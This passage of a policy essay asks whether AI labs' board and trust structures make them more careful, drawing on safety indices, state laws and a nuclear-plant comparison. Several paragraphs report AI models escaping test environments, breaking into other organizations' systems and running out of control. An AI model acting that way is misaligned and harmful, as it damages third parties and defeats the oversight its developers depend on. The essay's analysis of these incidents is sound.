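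Some customers also care a lot about price. Yeni Şafak reports that openly downloadable models processed more than half the text on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so it appears that many customers will pay more for a model they prefer, though they may prefer it for its coding rather than its safety. In an Associated Press story republished by Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked whether competition from permissive Chinese models would make American companies reconsider their restrictions.

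Insurers could put a price on hidden dangers. The risky release described earlier had a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $1 billion. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $20 million to cover the company's share. Waiting two months would avoid that premium but cost $100 million in profit, so the company would still launch. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, the premium would be at least $200 million, and waiting would be cheaper.

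That reasoning fails for the largest disasters. Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident because the damages could be so great, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A court also can't collect more than a company owns. Amodei wants to preserve companies' liability for harm caused by carelessness but doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

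A company's reputation depends on what becomes public. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already admitted to similar incidents. A customer who wants to punish one of these four competitors by switching has few alternatives, because all of them have had such incidents.

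Stock market rules can require companies to disclose some of this information. Anthropic's prospectus described four models that had escaped from their test environments in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thinks a public company's incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. Investors mostly want to know about dangers that could lower the share price, but disclosures about escaped models are useful to everyone else too.

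### Nuclear plants with profit-driven owners

The best case for market incentives comes from nuclear power, where an accident could be catastrophic. American utilities had been able to recover most of their costs through regulated prices. Starting in the late 1990s, they sold or transferred about half the country's reactors to companies that made their money by selling electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

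In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after these transfers with reactors that stayed with their utilities. She used records of events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, along with workers' radiation exposure and the regulator's serious enforcement actions. Safety did not get worse at the transferred plants, and on some measures it improved.

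The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor often can't make money. If a 1,000-megawatt plant sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, it loses about $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. The new owners had a stronger reason than the utilities to avoid shutdowns. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that transferred reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because they spent less time shut down.

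Hausman could measure fairly common problems but not the chance of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare for this kind of comparison. Companies may also have chosen to buy plants that were easier to improve. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that stronger profit incentives always make a dangerous business less safe. By contrast, in nursing homes bought by private equity firms, reducing nursing hours saved money without forcing the homes to close.

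Nuclear owners also worked under rules that AI companies don't have. Federal inspectors are stationed at every plant, and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose assessments its insurers take into account. A nuclear plant may lose sales if it doesn't fix a known fault quickly, whereas the lab with the hidden flaw loses sales if it waits.

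### Rules for all the competitors

A common rule can make waiting less of a disadvantage because the rival has to wait too. Suppose inspectors in the race model make both labs choose care of at least 0.9. Each lab would like to go lower, so both choose exactly 0.9. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Each lab's chance of a safe success rises from 25% to 45%, so even completely selfish labs should vote for the inspectors.

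*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. A rule that binds every company deals most directly with the contest, and liability deals with harm to others. Neither does much about impatience.

The inspectors would have to be careful about what they published. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams can't cooperate, knowing each other's capabilities makes them more reckless. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes work showing that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep slowing down together. A sensible compromise would be to publish whether each lab had followed the rules but show its technical results only to the inspectors.

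The United States has begun to introduce common rules, though most of them require companies to write things down and report them more than to wait:

| Rule | What it requires | How it could reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies by the end of 2026 | Through the auditors, if they report to directors |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | Directors must receive staff's internal safety reports at least quarterly |
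| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly through the risk of penalties |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Through the audits, if directors read them |

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Until those standards exist, a company could satisfy the accord with a weak internal team and a friendly auditor.

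California's quarterly reports are the clearest example of a common rule that works through boards. They give an engineer who knows of a hidden flaw a way to reach the directors that her team leader can't block, if she uses the internal reporting channel. The directors still decide what to do about her report. Incident reports go to state officials, so they would have much the same effect at a company with a weak board. Whether audits work through the board depends on whom the auditor reports to. An auditor who reports only to the chief executive adds little to the summaries that already pass up through management, while one who reports to independent directors gives them a source the executives don't control.

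These state laws also make it riskier to ignore a published promise. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks and can change them if they publish a justification. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the promises in the stricter document.

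The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that size won't persuade a lab to delay a launch if the delay would lose it $100 million, though the publicity might.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposals. Amodei compared the outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also remarks that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

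Amodei now wants a law that, beyond requiring reports, would let the government block dangerous models and make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A company that waited alone could fall far behind, but if every American company had to wait, their relative positions would change much less.

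Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind the American leaders, in which case the Americans would still be ahead after a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. But Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, the delay would use up most or all of the lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will require many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

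## Comparing AI companies by structure and by conduct

Rules that apply to every AI company still leave each one a lot of choice about how careful to be. If the governance view is right, companies with independent and empowered boards should use that freedom to keep more of their costly promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to build such boards, while Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have not.

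### Six companies

Any company's board can legally order managers to stop a launch. Few companies have given a body outside management a stated role in that decision:

| | Who controls the board | Duty to a mission | Body outside management with a stated power to block a release | Main sources of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Need for investors' money, a listing planned for 2027 |
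| Anthropic | The trust and the seven founders, neither alone | Directors balance a public benefit against returns | The board and the trust, when Anthropic argues that it adds little to the risk from competitors | Payments owed for computing power, public shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Google | None | None identified | Google's need for competitive products |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None | None | Advertising income, catching up with the leaders |
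| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | None since 2024 | None | Catching up with the leaders, SpaceX's public shareholders |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders | None | None publicly known | Cloud customers, its stake in OpenAI |

xAI had a mission duty for about a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it became a benefit corporation in April 2023, dropped that status in May 2024 and was still claiming it in court a year later. Someone who controls a company can abandon a mission as easily as adopt one, and in this case the public took at least a year to find out.

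### How three groups scored them

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

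One of the six domains, governance, includes an indicator for legal structures that put safety ahead of profit, so a company can earn points for having a trust whether or not the trust works. Removing this domain does not change the order of the companies, and neither does removing the domain on safety frameworks, which has its own governance indicator.

Removing the governance domain also discards some evidence about conduct, because its other three indicators cover how companies treat staff who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of whistleblowing policies out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's policy scored about the same as Anthropic's, although Google has no mission duty.

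*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at whether companies kept their promises. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

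None of the questions concerned boards. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20, so one different answer would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI. xAI never signed. The question closest to governance was whether a company gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Google passed it and the other four failed, including the two with the most elaborate boards. Without that question, Google and Microsoft would tie at 22.

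*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will find and handle catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "may consider". Risk governance makes up a quarter of the score. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Without governance, Anthropic drops to 29% and OpenAI stays at 33%, so Anthropic's lead came entirely from what it had written about governance.

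| | Safety index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Index without governance | White House commitments | Safety frameworks, 2025 | Frameworks without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.5 | 80% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.1 | 83% | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House commitments) | 2.01 | 2.0 | 77% | 20% | 23% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.0 | 67% | 21% | 23% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | 73% | 18% | 16% |
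| xAI | 0.65 | 0.5 | Did not sign | 16% | 16% |

(The index figures without governance are approximate, because they come from the published letter grades.)

### Do the companies with stronger boards score better?

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places on all three measures, even without the governance items. The governance view predicts this, but it could easily happen by chance. If six companies were ranked at random, these two would take the top two places one time in 15. With five companies, as in the index and the White House study, they would do so one time in 10. The three measures also draw on many of the same documents, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one.

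Google DeepMind is a problem for the governance view. Excluding the governance domain, its index score is about 0.1 below OpenAI's and about twice Meta's. Neither Google nor Meta has a duty to a mission or an outside body that can block a release, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. DeepMind's founders wanted an independent board and failed to get one, so their lab may show roughly how much worried founders can achieve without it.

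DeepMind's safety framework scored 13 percentage points lower than OpenAI's overall, and 10 points lower without the governance criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording. A lab inside a large corporation may be able to do careful work but find it harder to make firm promises.

The companies' conduct differed more by whether they belonged to an industry association than by whether they had an unusual board. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum met 74% of the White House indicators on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. Four of the six members (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) are ordinary corporations. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation outside the forum, met only 37%, though Microsoft had hired most of its staff by then. The forum probably didn't cause the difference,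 since its members are the companies with the most advanced models and the most people to write safety documents.

### Why the comparison is weak

The biggest difficulty is that founders choose both a company's structure and much of its conduct. Suppose five of ten AI companies have careful founders, who keep 80% of their costly promises, while the other founders keep 40%, whatever boards they have. Four of the careful founders set up a strong board, but only one of the others does. The companies with strong boards then keep 72% of their promises on average and the rest keep 48%, even though the boards have no effect.

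With hundreds of companies, researchers could look for careful founders with weak boards and careless founders with strong ones. Among the six AI companies, DeepMind is arguably the only example of the first kind, and there is no clear example of the second.

Two of the three measures are also too old to test OpenAI's present structure. The White House study covers conduct up to the end of 2024. The framework study used OpenAI's safety framework from April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company loosened it in February 2026. The index is more recent, but its evidence ends about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

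Uneven disclosure affects every score. In the White House study, companies got no credit for actions they had not published. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the companies to fill such gaps, but answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI did not answer in 2026, and its score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65. Some of that drop may be due to the unanswered survey, but reviewers also cited a serious harm involving xAI's Grok model, which people had used to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

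Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 over the same period, while Zuckerberg's control stayed the same. Reviewers noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed. This fits the view that conduct depends on leaders' character, though Meta was also publishing more because new laws were about to require it.

The experts also have their own views. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, and two of Encode's staff signed Not For Private Gain's critical review of OpenAI in September 2026. One reviewer can't change the average much, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the index is also fairly small.

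These studies rate companies' documents more than their conduct, which is their most serious weakness for judging reliability. xAI's framework scored about as well as Microsoft's except on governance, although xAI had released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised. Stelling and colleagues add that an early draft of the framework contained specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final version of the framework, published a month after the model's release, left the specific thresholds out.

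OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of AI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company can earn points for promising to publish an assessment long before anyone can check whether it did.

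### Similar failures under different boards

Scores are based on what companies choose to disclose, but incidents are harder to hide, at least after the victim notices. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within nine days of each other that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta and Google later admitted to similar incidents. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's board, a trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic's, and one man controls Meta's, yet none of these arrangements prevented the incidents.

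The failures differed in seriousness. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models already had internet access. Good Morning America reports that this resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of those known in September.

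Nobody can compare how often such incidents happen at each company. Anthropic found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but there is no matching figure for its test runs, and the two companies may not count the same things. A company that searches harder will also find more incidents, so Anthropic's record would seem better if it had never looked.

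The labs also share working practices that have little to do with their boards. They test hacking ability on models without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to hack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, where the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the test and deliberately gave the model internet access. The model still took unauthorized actions. A stronger board at Anthropic could hardly have supervised that test, though it might have asked for a better-behaved model.

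Boards may make more difference to what a company does after a failure. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its old tests. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other labs to do the same. Google disclosed its incident only after a newspaper asked. This contrast favors Anthropic, the company with the trust, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and hiding a known break-in from investors would have been a legal risk.

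The companies' promises to pause have also weakened under every kind of board. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped such promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some safeguards depend on what competitors do in early 2025, and Anthropic did not do so until February 2026. Anthropic's structure may have helped its stricter policy last a year longer, or its founders may have believed in it more.

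In one case from early 2026, AI companies behaved differently toward the same customer. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. xAI has committed to supplying the military "without ideological constraints". Anthropic's refusal was costly, which makes it better evidence than a high score for a policy document. But it was also public and could win the company admirers among staff and customers, so it is less informative than a promise kept when nobody is watching.

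The index's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human made the final decision. Even a company that keeps its stated limits can disappoint people who expected those limits to prevent more.

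### OpenAI before and after 2023

Comparing OpenAI before and after its board changed removes some of these problems, because Altman ran the company throughout, apart from five days. In November 2023, most of the directors who had fired him left, and their replacements were, according to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*, friendlier to the company's for-profit goals. If the earlier board kept OpenAI careful, the company's conduct should have become worse after the change.

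In May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team that was meant to control superhuman AI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness as three more safety teams that the company closed over the next two years or so. OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness, and a company can close a team while keeping its people and their work.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the model's risk ratings for each type of danger until August. In December 2023, the company had promised a public scorecard of such ratings.

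But supervision was weak before the firing too, because by Toner's account Altman had kept the old directors poorly informed. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework and its safety committee after the firing, so at least formally it had more safety rules under the new board than under the old one.

A lot else changed at the same time. ChatGPT had turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer business within a year, Microsoft had just invested heavily, and Google and Anthropic were releasing competing products. Several of the people who cared most about safety left, some because of how the crisis ended. Their departure could have made OpenAI less careful even if the old directors had stayed on the board.

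### OpenAI before and after 2025

The 2025 restructuring should be a better test, because the agreements with the attorneys general put specific duties in writing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed that it was keeping another eight. It marked three as potentially broken and judged the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those.

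Four of the five confirmed commitments concern fairly formal matters, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters and whether it still publishes its Charter. The fifth is the safety committee's power to require changes or halt a release, which the campaign confirmed from Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays. In the testimony quoted, Kolter doesn't say whether either delay came after the restructuring.

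The three commitments in doubt matter much more for safety: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The campaign is not neutral, since it has opposed OpenAI from before the restructuring, but it did mark OpenAI as compliant where it could check.

The index offers a rough comparison over time. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic's fell by 0.01 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, although neither had restructured in the months before. OpenAI had completed its restructuring only weeks before the December edition, so most of the conduct behind that score must date from before the change. If the new rules had quickly made OpenAI much more or much less careful, its score should have moved away from the others', but it did not. The grades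 are too coarse to reveal a small effect, and the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions.

The restructuring also changed OpenAI's finances by removing the caps on investors' profits and the risk that earlier funding would turn into debt. Two months later SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The Fletcher School reports that by early February 2026 OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion with SoftBank. New investors expecting unlimited returns might make the company less careful, but California's safety law, which took effect in January, might offset that effect and leave the company's score unchanged.

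The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weak evidence of a change in conduct. It appeared in a tax filing that became public in November 2025 but covered 2024, before the new structure existed. The title of Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also indicates that OpenAI had a long habit of rewriting the statement.

The models also became far more capable. OpenAI's 2022 models could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, no matter how carelessly the company tested them. A serious incident in 2026 therefore shows that OpenAI's care did not keep up with its models' capabilities, but it doesn't prove that the company had become less careful.

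The most encouraging change is in how OpenAI handles flagship models. In 2024 it released GPT-4o before publishing the full risk ratings. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor alignment results. It did so after the new duties took effect, as we would expect if the governance view is right, but California's investigation gave OpenAI a good reason to hold the model back regardless of who was on its board.
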